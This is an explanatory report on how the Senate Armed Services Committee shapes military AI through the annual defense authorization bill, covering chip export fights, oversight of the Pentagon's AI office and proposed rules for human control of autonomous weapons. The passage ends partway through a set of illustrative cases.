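# The Senate Armed Services Committee and military AI oversight through the annual defense bill

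## How the committee turns concerns about AI into defense law

The Senate Armed Services Committee, which has 27 members, oversees the Department of Defense. Most of its influence comes from writing the Senate's version of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), a large annual bill that sets defense policy and authorizes defense spending but does not provide the money. The House Armed Services Committee writes the other version, and the two chambers then have to agree on one text. Rosenberg (2026) reports in *Congress Struggles to Finalize a Plan to Avert a Shutdown* that Congress has passed the bill for 65 straight years.

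That record is why so much AI policy ends up in the defense bill. Congress has passed few stand-alone laws on AI, so a senator with an AI proposal, military or not, has good reason to put it in a bill that is almost certain to reach the president.

Roger Wicker, a Republican from Mississippi, chairs the committee. Jack Reed, a Democrat from Rhode Island, is the ranking member (the senior member of the minority party) and was chairman from 2021 until January 2025. They and their House counterparts, Mike Rogers and Adam Smith, lead the negotiation over the defense bill's final text each year.

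### The Cybersecurity Subcommittee and the committee's limits

Much of the committee's AI work goes through its Cybersecurity Subcommittee, one of seven subcommittees. John McCain, then the chairman, set it up in January 2017, just after US intelligence agencies had blamed Russia for hacking during the 2016 election. McCain had wanted a Senate select committee for cyber matters, but the Senate's leaders rejected the idea, whereas a subcommittee needed only his own committee's agreement. Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, was its first chair. Joe Manchin of West Virginia took over in 2021, and Rounds returned in 2025.

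The subcommittee took up AI because it already oversaw the department's networks and cyber forces, and military AI depends on the same software, data and computing. In April 2023 Manchin and Rounds held a hearing on AI and machine learning in defense operations, with witnesses from the research organization RAND and the defense technology companies Palantir and Shift5. Later that year Rounds was one of four senators who ran the Senate's closed-door forums on AI. The subcommittee shares responsibility for military AI with others. The Subcommittee on Emerging Threats and Capabilities handles much of defense research, and other subcommittees oversee the ships, aircraft and vehicles into which the services put AI.

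The committee's most important limit is money. An NDAA can authorize a sum for an AI program, but the Pentagon cannot spend it until Congress passes an appropriations act, which a different committee writes. The two committees usually try to match. *Defense, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of its spending bill for fiscal year (FY) 2027, funds a 3.6 percent military pay raise and describes it as consistent with the Armed Services Committee's bill. But the appropriators also make large choices of their own, such as moving nearly $69 billion that the administration had requested as one-time mandatory spending into the regular annual budget. Sometimes Congress doesn't pass a defense appropriations bill at all. The committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* notes that the military spent all of FY2025 under a continuing resolution,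 a stopgap that mostly carries the previous year's funding forward. The Pentagon generally can't start new programs under a stopgap, so even a fully authorized AI project may have to wait.

Other committees' jurisdictions limit the subjects the Armed Services Committee can take up alone. The Commerce Committee handles civilian AI, including consumer protection and technical standards. The Intelligence Committee oversees the spy agencies, several of which are part of the Department of Defense, and writes its own authorization bill. The Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee covers how civilian agencies buy and use AI. The Senate Banking Committee handles export controls, which determine whether an American company may sell an AI chip to China. Senators from all these committees try to attach measures to the NDAA, and the boundaries between committees matter a great deal once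 the final negotiation starts.

### The yearly cycle, with the FY2027 bill as the case

The cycle begins with the president's budget request, usually early in the year. For FY2027, which began on 1 October 2026, the administration asked for $1.5 trillion. *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) breaks this into a base budget of $1.15 trillion and $350 billion that Republicans hoped to pass through reconciliation, a budget procedure that the Senate minority cannot filibuster. The request comes with program-by-program justifications, where the committee's staff can see what the Pentagon plans to spend on AI.

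In the hearings that follow, the secretary of defense, the service chiefs and the combatant commanders testify about their plans, and subcommittees hear from officials and outside experts on narrower subjects. Senators use the hearings to get commitments on the record, while the staff collects proposals for the bill from members' offices, the Defense Department and industry.

The committee then amends its draft and votes on it in a session called the markup. The Senate committee does most of this behind closed doors, and its subcommittees go first. It approved its FY2027 bill by 18 votes to 9, a much wider split than the 26 to 1 vote on the previous year's bill. The House Armed Services Committee had finished its own markup on 4 June, after what Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026) calls "politically charged debates" on subjects including the war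 with Iran.

The committee then reports the bill, which means sending it to the full Senate. It reported the FY2027 text as S. 4784 on 15 June 2026. A written committee report accompanies the bill, explaining its provisions and often directing the department to brief the committee on other subjects. Those directions aren't law, but the department usually follows them because the committee will also write next year's bill.

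The Senate majority normally needs 60 votes to advance a bill on the floor. In July, Democrats blocked the FY2027 bill there to protest the administration's handling of the Iran war (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*, 2026). The House passed its version, H.R. 8800, the same month by 216 to 212, largely along party lines (Williams, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, 2026). *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026), written in mid-October, therefore compares a bill that the full House had passed with one that only a Senate committee had approved.

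Conference merges the House and Senate versions, but formal conference committees have become rare. In most recent years, the four leaders of the two armed services committees and their staffs have privately negotiated a single text, published it, and sent it to each chamber for a vote with little or no chance to amend it. A provision that won a vote in one chamber can therefore be dropped without a vote. The president then signs or vetoes the bill. Donald Trump vetoed the FY2021 bill, and Congress overrode the veto.

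As of 7 December 2026, the FY2027 bill had not got that far. Senate Majority Leader John Thune had started moving a shell bill, a placeholder into which leaders can insert a finished text, to carry the NDAA together with stopgap funding and a farm bill. Rosenberg describes negotiators as near a deal on the NDAA but not finished. The Senate dropped a procedural vote planned for that evening. House Republican leaders preferred a separate bill that would fund the government through 19 March and leave the rest of the package unresolved. Bills that haven't become law lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. The AI clauses in S. 4784 are only the committee's proposals unless a final text includes them.

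### The tools

Inside the bill and around it, the committee has a fairly small set of instruments:

- A reporting requirement orders the department to give Congress a written account of some subject by a set date.
- A notification requirement obliges the department to tell the committees when it takes a particular step, such as waiving a rule, usually within a fixed number of days.
- A funding limitation withholds part of a program's money until the department delivers a stated report or briefing.
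- Codification writes an existing department policy into statute, so that the department can no longer change it alone.
- A prohibition forbids the department to do something, or to spend money on it.
- A hearing puts officials or experts under questioning on the record.
- A nomination gives the committee the chance to question the president's choice for a senior defense post, and to hold that person up, before the full Senate votes.

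These tools differ in how much resistance they meet. Hardly anyone fights a reporting requirement, which takes some staff time and closes off no options, but the department faces little consequence for sending a thin report six months late. A funding limitation adds a financial consequence. Codification and prohibitions bind the department most tightly, so they attract the most opposition from the Pentagon, the White House and contractors. The committee also pushes harder when it trusts the department less. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes the year before the FY2027 bill as one of public disagreements between Congress and the Pentagon. The committee has applied several of these tools to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, the Pentagon's central office for data and AI, and to the department's policy on autonomous weapons.

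### Two AI proposals that failed in the FY2026 negotiation

The FY2026 bill, which Congress finished in December 2025, shows how much the conference step can change. The Senate passed its own version that autumn by 77 to 20, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *ICYMI*, and passed the negotiated text in December by the same vote. Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Banking Committee, had listed a housing bill among his three priorities in the autumn version. The committee's *Chairman Scott Celebrates Key Banking Committee National Security Wins* (2025) does not list that bill among the wins he claimed in the final text. Two AI proposals failed in the same negotiation.

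One was the GAIN AI Act, from Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who sits on both the Armed Services and Banking committees. His office describes it as ensuring that American companies could get advanced AI chips before they were exported to China or other adversaries. A chipmaker such as Nvidia would have had to offer its best processors to US buyers first, and could have sold them to a country of concern only once that demand was met. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, supported it, as did Microsoft, a major buyer of such chips. Supporters argued that chips were scarce, so each one sold to China left one fewer for American companies and universities, and that the sales also helped a military rival.

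Nvidia said that it never deprived American customers to serve foreign ones, and that the bill would restrict competition worldwide to solve a problem that did not exist. The White House also opposed the measure. David Sacks, its AI adviser at the time, had argued that selling American chips abroad keeps foreign developers dependent on American technology. The two sides did disagree about whether chips were scarce, but that probably wasn't their only disagreement. If supply was ample, a first-refusal rule would have required little of Nvidia beyond paperwork. The rule would have restricted Nvidia most when chips were short, by limiting sales to China, and many of its supporters wanted such a limit anyway.

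The Senate-passed version included the provision, but negotiators left it out of the final bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the removal to lobbying by Nvidia with White House backing. Banks later said Nvidia had spent $5 million opposing his bill. His office says the administration included the core principles of GAIN AI in its January 2026 rule on exports of the H200, an older and less powerful Nvidia chip. His office has an interest in playing down the defeat, but its claim has some basis, since the rule requires exporters to show that sales to China will not leave American buyers short.

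The other proposal would have overridden state AI laws. Republican leaders had already tried this once in 2025, with a ten-year moratorium in a budget bill, but the Senate removed it by a vote of 99 to 1. In November they tried again through the NDAA, and Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that they were circulating new language. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise led the effort and Trump endorsed it. They and much of the AI industry argued that fifty sets of state rules would slow American companies in a race with China, and that one federal standard should replace them.

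Opponents answered that Congress had passed no general AI law, so preemption would remove state protections, such as those on deepfakes and children's use of chatbots, without putting a federal standard in their place. Democrats held this view, as did many Republican governors and state attorneys general and some Republican senators, who also disliked Washington overruling the states. In early December, Scalise conceded that the defense bill was not the best place for the measure. The final text did not include it.

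Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order against state AI regulation on 11 December 2025. In *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025), The Markup expected the order to hit California hardest because it has the most AI rules. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the question went back to Congress. In June 2026 Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, offered a draft that would preempt state AI laws for three years. One safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). After the Democrats' gains in the November midterms, Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thought a federal standard was possible but did not think the patchwork of state laws would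 end.

Neither proposal was mainly about the Department of Defense. Export controls and the preemption of state law belong to other committees, so such measures need the consent of those committees' leaders as well as the armed services negotiators, and the White House and the affected companies press all of them. A provision for the AI Futures Steering Committee, a new body inside the Pentagon, had an easier path and survived the same conference. Subject matter doesn't fully explain the difference, since Scott's Banking Committee got through several of its own measures that did not have the president and the world's most valuable chipmaker against them.

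### Chips again in the FY2027 bill

The export-control fight returned in 2026 with better odds. On 14 July, the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) prematurely announced success for Banks's new bill. The measure, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act were all to go into the manager's amendment, a package of changes that the committee's leaders bring to the floor. Democrats blocked the bill that same week, and an item posted by Banks's office the next day described much as "still in flux". Beijing took the threat seriously enough to denounce it, as Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

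According to Faisal, the AI OVERWATCH Act would stop sales of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation ahead of the H200, to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It would also give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad, so that officials could find diverted ones. The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines from companies such as ASML in the Netherlands, and would give allied governments 150 days to align their own controls. Negotiators have already softened the MATCH Act. An earlier draft banned servicing restricted machines in China, but ASML would now be able to service them with US permission.

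House and Senate leaders agreed to put all three measures in the final NDAA, and on 3 December Scott gave the last approval they needed. He had not signaled support for them before, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His approval came shortly before his committee questioned Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who acknowledged that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. The politics had changed in a year, and Banks was also asking less of the White House than GAIN AI's backers had, because he presents his new bill as writing Trump's existing restrictions into law. The measures bind no one until Congress passes the final text, and GAIN AI had also looked safe after the Senate passed it.

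Section 1248 of S. 4784, a much more modest provision on the same subject, would require a yearly assessment of what certain AI chips contribute to China's military. It needs Scott's approval less because it would not block any sales and because armed services committees routinely deal with foreign military capabilities. The assessments would be useful later if Congress gets a 30-day window to block export licenses, since members would need better evidence of the chips' military value than they had in the GAIN AI fight, when both sides relied largely on assertion.

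## Building and supervising the Pentagon's AI office

The Pentagon's central AI office has had three names since 2018. Congress required the department to put someone in charge of AI, and later gave that person's organization a higher rank and its own power to sign contracts. The department made most of the other decisions, including the mergers and moves that produced the current office.

### From the Joint AI Center to the CDAO

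Section 238 of the FY2019 NDAA, which became law in August 2018, required the secretary of defense to name, within a year, one senior official with principal responsibility for coordinating work on AI. That official had to write a strategic plan, move AI from laboratories into use faster, and oversee AI policy. Until then, the military services and defense agencies had run AI projects largely on their own.

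Section 238 also defined AI. A system qualifies if it meets any one of five criteria: it can handle varying and unpredictable circumstances without much human oversight, or learns from experience; it does tasks that need humanlike perception or planning; it is designed to think or act like a human; it is designed to act rationally; or it approximates a cognitive task with techniques such as machine learning. The definition was broad enough to cover large language models without amendment, though it arguably also covers a 1990s route-planning program. The FY2027 Senate bill still relies on this definition in several sections and adds a narrower one for AI agents.

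Section 1051 of the same law created the 15-member National Security Commission on AI. The leaders of six congressional committees, including the Senate Armed Services Committee, chose 12 members, and the secretaries of defense and commerce chose the other three. Elise Stefanik, a Republican on the House Armed Services Committee, had first proposed the commission, so the Senate committee was only partly responsible for its creation. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it.

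Deputy Defense Secretary Patrick Shanahan ordered the creation of a Joint AI Center in June 2018, about seven weeks before section 238 became law, and put it under the Defense Department's chief information officer. The department later named the center's director as the official that section 238 required.

In the FY2021 NDAA, Congress moved the center up to report to the deputy secretary and let its director award up to $75 million a year in new contracts. Before that, the center had to buy through other organizations' contracting offices.

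The commission had urged Congress to bring the center closer to the department's top leaders. The FY2021 law also included its proposals for a steering committee on emerging technology and for subsidies to American chipmaking, although senators and committees outside defense did most of the work on the chip measure. The FY2022 law added training in emerging technology for senior leaders, performance measures for the department's AI and a pilot program for shared data repositories, all close to the commission's recommendations. Congress did not create the digital service academy the commission wanted for training government technologists, or the White House council it proposed for technology competition.

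The department initiated the 2022 merger itself. According to the DoD Inspector General (2024), a memo from the deputy secretary on 8 December 2021 combined four organizations into the CDAO: the Joint AI Center, the chief data officer, the Defense Digital Service (a team of software specialists) and the office that ran the ADVANA data platform. The new office began initial operations by 1 February 2022. An earlier defense bill, the FY2020 NDAA, limited what the memo could do. It required the chief data officer to report through the chief information officer, so the chief data officer worked for the CDAO day to day but kept that formal reporting line (Congressional Research Service, 2025).

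### What witnesses asked for in 2021 and 2023

Schmidt testified before the full committee on 23 February 2021, a week before his commission published its final report. He called Chinese leadership in key technologies a national crisis and asked for White House direction of technology policy, a better supply of technical talent in government and much more research money. The commission's report recommended spending at least $8 billion a year on defense AI research by 2025.

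The FY2022 law contained the training and measurement provisions, which cost little. But the department requested only $1.8 billion for AI in FY2025, far less than the commission wanted, even allowing for differences in what counts as AI. Schmidt's testimony probably did more to make AI a regular subject of the defense bill than to change what the department spent on it.

The Cybersecurity Subcommittee held its hearing in April 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. An open letter was then calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Rounds asked the witnesses about a pause, and they opposed it. Josh Lospinoso of Shift5 argued that the military was failing to collect most of the data its own vehicles and weapons produced, which left it with little to train AI on. Shyam Sankar of Palantir wanted the department to buy and field commercial software much faster.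 Both companies stood to gain from this advice.

Jason Matheny, the president of RAND, was more worried about the technology itself. He proposed using the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that gives the president powers over industry, to make companies report large computing clusters and large training runs. He also wanted defense contracts to require cloud providers to check who their customers were and AI developers to guard their models against theft.

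President Biden's executive order on AI adopted the reporting idea that October, using the same law. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which ended the requirement. The committee's own response, in the FY2024 NDAA, was less ambitious than what Matheny wanted, but a new president could not revoke it by order. The act set up a governing council for the CDAO, a program paying outside researchers to find flaws in AI models, and a study of weaknesses in military AI.

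### The office now

In August 2025 the department moved the CDAO again, from the deputy secretary to the under secretary for research and engineering. Congress had chosen the deputy secretary's level for the Joint AI Center, and some analysts warned that the move could make the work a lower priority. Andrew Mapes, then the acting principal deputy, told Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the change let the office move much faster because the department's innovation organizations now answered to one technology chief. Officials rarely criticize a reorganization they work under, but a research chief with a direct interest in AI may well give the office more attention than a deputy secretary who has to run the whole department.

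The CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026, after Trump ordered agencies in September to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their official language. Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026), a repost of the Pentagon's announcement, says existing programs and partnerships will continue without interruption. An executive order can't amend a statute, and the FY2027 Senate bill assigns new tasks to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer.

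Cameron Stanley leads the office, with Mapes as principal deputy. The office's website used to name other officials but now lists only those two posts, according to *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026). Pentagon spokespeople would not tell Vincent who now runs the Maven Smart System, the Palantir-built software that commanders use to follow a battle and combine intelligence. An anonymous source said that the program's director had left the post and that several other senior jobs were empty. The committee can still get names by asking for them, but outside experts and companies have lost an easy way to see who is responsible for what.

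The office's money is spread over several budget lines. The largest line clearly tied to the office in the bill's research tables is Alpha-1, which supports shared data and AI infrastructure. The department requested $969.8 million for Alpha-1 in FY2027. A separate line for the office's demonstration work is $11.2 million.

Other organizations are forming alongside the CDAO. Section 917 of the FY2027 Senate bill proposes a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command, which would handle some of the military's work on AI-driven machines separately from the CDAO. On 30 September 2026, without waiting for the bill to pass, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer.

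### What the auditors found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, has reviewed the Pentagon's AI work repeatedly since 2022. Its reviews are some of the best evidence on whether the AI office follows Congress's requirements and its own plans.

The first of these covered strategy and inventory. The department had counted at least 685 AI projects in 2021, but GAO found it had no full plan for completing the list. GAO also recommended a better strategy. The CDAO issued one in November 2023, and GAO marked that recommendation as implemented.

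In October 2026, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reported 378 AI "use cases" as of that February. A use case is a specific situation in which somebody uses AI. The earlier figure of 685 counted projects, so Congress still has almost no way to tell from the two counts whether military AI has grown or shrunk.

GAO reported in 2023 that the Pentagon had no department-wide guidance for buying AI. Airforce Technology, a trade publication, noted that the department also had no concrete plan or timeline for producing any. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) found that the Pentagon was among four agencies that did not require their staff to collect lessons from AI purchases, so a buyer in one part of the department could easily repeat another's mistake.

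The workforce review, also from 2023, has had the weakest response. DefenseScoop reported that the department could not say who belonged to its AI workforce or which jobs needed AI skills. GAO asked for a timeline for finishing that work, and the department partly agreed. In August 2024 it promised to label the relevant jobs by September 2026 but said it needed more money to carry out the recommendation in full. A year later, GAO had received no further information.

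The committee requested the October 2026 review in the written report on its FY2025 bill. The review covered Responsible AI, the department's name for its effort to make AI systems safe and trustworthy. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that the CDAO had filled only three of the ten jobs authorized for this work as of February 2026. A blog summary, Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), gives more of the findings. The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Joint Staff officials had trouble coordinating their part of the plan, and the Air Force struggled to learn from other organizations' practices. Of the plan's 64 lines of effort, 29 were incomplete in April 2026.

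CDAO officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the office restructured. The vacancies may also be deliberate. The department's January 2026 AI strategy prioritized speed and, according to GAO, described Responsible AI as using models without supplier restrictions that might limit lawful military uses. An office that follows this strategy has less reason to hire an AI ethicist, which was one of the ten positions.

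GAO recommended a charter for the council and action on staffing, and the department agreed to both. GAO also took the less usual step of suggesting that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out earlier recommendations on collaboration and the AI workforce. Those earlier recommendations were still open in May 2026, according to Bot Mutiny.

### Withholding money over the War Data Platform

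Section 1629 of the FY2027 Senate bill limits funding for the CDAO in connection with the War Data Platform, formerly ADVANA, which combines data from across the department for analysis. The platform began as a tool for financial audits and grew as more organizations added applications to it. In September 2026 the department announced that the platform had received a clean audit opinion on its financial controls, according to Newsroom America. That kind of audit doesn't cover the committee's questions, which are about how the platform grows and who pays for it.

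Under the text posted on BillSponsor, the CDAO could commit no more than 85 percent of the Alpha-1 money until it briefed both armed services committees. The briefing would have to cover how the office decides which applications to add, shares costs with the organizations that use them, and measures whether adding and removing applications works well. It would also have to include a plan for opening parts of the program to competition. Booz Allen Hamilton has long been the main contractor, so competition could matter a good deal to companies that want the work.

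In the bill's funding table, the committee authorized $719.825 million of the $969.825 million requested and labeled the other $250 million "unjustified growth". Withholding 15 percent of the authorized amount, about $108 million, leaves the office free to commit about $612 million before the briefing.

The hold would therefore restrict spending only once the office had committed the $612 million, not as soon as the bill became law. Research money normally stays available for two years, but a program manager planning a year of contracts would still want the matter settled early. Because a briefing is also a small expense next to $108 million, the department would almost certainly deliver it.

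The quality of the briefing is less certain. The clause releases the money once the CDAO provides a briefing with the listed contents, and the committees would not have to approve the strategy, so a weak competition plan would meet the requirement about as well as a strong one. The $250 million cut is more than twice the size of the hold, and a briefing would not restore it. If the final law and the appropriators kept the cut, it would probably affect the program more than the hold would.

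### New tasks in the FY2027 bill

Four other sections would give the CDAO new work or require new information about its systems. Section 1641 would have it build a department-wide "ecosystem" for AI agents, meaning systems that can plan and carry out tasks of many steps with limited human involvement. Its main parts are:

- a searchable registry of approved agents, so that one service can reuse what another has built
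- a process for testing agents before and after release, updating them and retiring them
- rules on who may publish or modify an agent
- technical standards that let agents work across different networks and classification levels
- usage tracking and a way to charge organizations for the agents they use.

This would be a practical improvement if it worked, since without a registry the services are likely to pay several times for much the same agent. But the section sets no deadline for creating the ecosystem, only one of 15 January 2028 for a roadmap and a briefing on it. A separate section assigns security standards for agents to a different official.

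Two of the sections deal with GenAI.mil, the department's platform for generative AI. The platform followed the work of Task Force Lima, which the department set up in the CDAO in August 2023 to find out where generative AI could help the military and what risks it brought. The task force closed in December 2024. A year later the department launched GenAI.mil with Google's Gemini and then added models from other companies.

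Section 1643 would require yearly briefings on the platform from April 2027 to April 2029. The department would have to report how many people registered and came back, which models they picked, how long their prompts were, how often they asked follow-up questions and whether they finished the training modules. The stated purpose is to learn how well the workforce understands AI, but some of the measures suit that purpose badly. The bill treats prompt length as a sign of depth and complexity, though a prompt may be long only because the user pasted in a 40-page document to summarize. The list also omits whether the answers were right and whether the platform saved anyone time, which would be better measures of its value to the military.

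Section 1646 would have the CDAO put more models and applications on GenAI.mil and remove obstacles for small businesses. The office would have to give Congress a four-year strategy with yearly goals by September 2027, and brief the committees each year on what it planned to add or drop over the next 24 months. It would have to notify them of any change to that plan, and explain it, within 30 days after the change. The notice would come too late for Congress to stop a model's removal, but the department would have to give a reason on the record. More suppliers could reduce the department's dependence on any one company, but they would also give the office more products to test and secure. A target for small-business contracts would not in itself improve the models.

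Section 1644 looks the most likely to change a decision. The CDAO would have to forecast the department's demand for AI from data such as computing use, user numbers and token counts (tokens are the small units of text that models process, and suppliers often charge by them). It would also have to give the raw data to the Pentagon's Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation office, which checks the services' spending plans before the budget goes to Congress. Analysts there could then challenge a service that asked for too much or too little computing power. The timetable is odd, because the first yearly briefing is supposed to accompany the FY2028 budget, which would normally reach Congress in February 2027, but the initial briefing on the method is not due until that September.

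Together with section 1629, these provisions would require at least 16 briefings, strategies and roadmaps by the end of 2030, not counting notices of changes. That is a real burden for an office that is being reorganized and reportedly has several senior posts empty. Some of the reporting would take little work, because GenAI.mil presumably logs its users already. The committee also has a better case for requesting this information because the office now publishes less about itself. Field reads many provisions in both chambers' bills as efforts to check the Pentagon's power over policy, which Congress can't do much of without basic facts.

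The record so far suggests that the department produces documents when asked for them. GAO asked for a better AI strategy and got one, but its request for a timeline to define the AI workforce, a slower and more expensive job, was still open more than two years later. On that evidence, the demand forecast has a fair chance of improving performance because a budget office would use it, while the GenAI.mil usage figures will mostly add reporting unless the committee also asks for results. None of the five sections would order the department to carry out GAO's open workforce recommendations. Negotiators could still add that order to the final text, and it would probably help the office more than another annual briefing.

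## Human control and testing of AI in weapons

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The Pentagon's main rule on these weapons is Directive 3000.09, a policy that the department wrote for itself and can rewrite. The directive has been in force since 2012, and the department last revised it in January 2023. Sections 1647 and 1653 of the FY2027 Senate bill would put much of it into law.

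### What the directive requires

The Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American policy does not require a human to approve every strike, so an operator can exercise that judgment by deciding where and when to launch a weapon that then finds its own target.

The directive's main safeguard is senior review. Before formal development of an autonomous weapon begins, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve it. Before fielding, the under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and the vice chairman must approve it again. They review the testing, the legal review, and whether the weapon stays within the time and area its commander intended. Semi-autonomous weapons,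 which engage only targets that a person has selected, are exempt from these reviews, as are some defenses against incoming missiles. The deputy secretary can waive the reviews for urgent military need.

The argument is mostly about the word "appropriate". The US government has long held that no single level of human judgment suits every weapon. A sailor defending a ship in open water has seconds to act and few civilians nearby. An officer sending drones into a town usually has more time and much more to check. Critics accept that circumstances differ but object that the term sets no minimum. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the term has lacked a clear definition. Without one, it is hard for an outsider to show that the Defense Department used too little judgment.

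At first, Congress only required the Defense Department to provide information. The FY2024 NDAA requires the department to notify the defense committees within 30 days of changing Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons. The FY2025 law added yearly reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. It also stated a policy that AI should not weaken the principle that humans must act to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The FY2026 law required the department to report waivers of the directive. None of these measures limited the conventional weapons the department could build.

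### What section 1647 would add

Section 1647 began as the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a Democratic bill introduced on 8 June 2026 by Jack Reed and Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defense appropriations subcommittee. The committee's Republican majority accepted most of it into the defense bill, along with large parts of a bill from Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat on the committee. Kelly wanted humans to keep authority over lethal force, as O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*. The Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic over surveillance and autonomous weapons had helped put the subject on the agenda.

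The section opens with a policy to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI, as far as practicable, with appropriate human oversight. Coons and Reed had proposed the same goal with "continuous and rigorous" oversight, but the committee replaced that phrase with "appropriate," the disputed word in the directive.

The section then sorts systems into two levels. A weapon is Level 1 if its failure would pose little or no risk to human life or safety, and Level 2 if the risk is moderate or high. An AI tool is Level 2 if it uses data protected by privacy or health law, or if its failure would severely harm its mission. The levels are based on risk and don't specify what a person must do, although the bill calls them "levels of human judgment". They mainly affect testing, since a Level 2 system must meet all twelve of the section's test requirements, while a Level 1 system must meet only the relevant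 ones.

A list of design features from Kelly's bill does more to define human control. Operators should be able to supervise a weapon, stop it from using force, and take manual control when an enemy jams or deceives it. They should get enough information to understand how it makes decisions, and the system should keep records that let investigators reconstruct an attack. Operators would also need regular checks that they can still identify targets by hand.

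Like the directive, the section requires one review before development and another before fielding, but its approvals expire after three years. It also covers older systems that the directive exempted, unless they fit one of the section's own exceptions. However, fewer officials would have to agree. The under secretary for research and engineering, or anyone else the secretary designates, would decide after consulting the vice chairman, and the under secretary for policy would lose a formal vote. The research under secretary also oversees the CDAO, so the official who judges whether a system is ready would also be responsible for getting AI into use quickly.

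The office of the director of operational test and evaluation tests whether weapons work under combat-like conditions. The director would have to ensure that systems work against an enemy who adapts, and that testers look for unexpected behavior, try cyberattacks and check that software changes haven't damaged safety features.

The department would also have to keep a central repository of accidents and near misses, modeled on aviation safety reporting. For example, if a drone locked onto an ambulance and an operator stopped it in time, the unit would have to report it. Under Kelly's version, Congress would have received classified briefings on these incidents twice a year. The committee dropped the briefings but kept a yearly report on the whole section until 2037, which might not describe individual failures.

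Unless another statute allows it, the secretary could not use AI or autonomy to decide whether to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, to conduct certain surveillance of people in the United States, or to apply lethal force without appropriate human judgment. The nuclear ban is firmer than the FY2025 policy statement, though it covers only the decision, not the warning and planning systems that inform it.

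### How it compares with the other bills

Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* and New York Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* are stricter than the committee's text in important ways.

| | Section 1647 | Coons–Reed | Kelly | Gillibrand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | Allowed after review | Allowed after review | Allowed after review; testing director must certify those that can act unsupervised | Banned, except for some defensive and non-lethal uses |
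| Who clears them for fielding | Research under secretary or another designee | Research under secretary | Director of operational testing | Secretary of defense, for the excepted uses |
| Nuclear weapons | No AI decision to launch or detonate | No AI decision to launch | No specific rule | No AI launch, detonation or target selection |
| People in the United States | Bans monitoring, except under applicable law | Same, but also requires a warrant | No specific rule | Bans listed kinds of analysis, with exceptions |

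The committee's most important cut was the warrant requirement. Coons and Reed wanted the department to get a warrant based on probable cause before using AI to track someone in the country. Without that requirement, the ban mostly forbids what other laws already forbid, because it exempts activities that comply with "applicable provisions of law". Gillibrand's bill instead names the practices it would restrict, such as mapping a person's daily movements, scoring someone as a threat or compiling a watchlist. Elissa Slotkin of Michigan and Adam Schiff of California also offered proposals. The Arms Control Association judges the committee's text less specific on domestic surveillance than the other Democrats' proposals.

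The committee also removed two loopholes from the Coons–Reed bill. One let the research under secretary put off an updated legal review for more than a year during a conflict. The other exempted a weapon without continuous human monitoring if the secretary found it safer than supervised alternatives and no congressional defense committee objected within 30 days. Letting a single committee block an exemption would probably have raised a constitutional problem, because the Supreme Court struck down legislative vetoes in 1983.

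Field describes the House bill, H.R. 8800, as generally more favorable to industry and the Senate bill as more rigid in places. This comparison covers innovation policy as a whole, but it suggests that the reviews and their three-year renewals could meet resistance in the House-Senate negotiation.

### Four cases

An Army drone that circled over a ten-kilometer square and attacked any air-defense radar it found would be a Level 2 weapon. It would need both reviews and full testing, and it would have to stay within set limits of time and area or get more input from an operator. Nobody would have to approve the particular radar it attacked.

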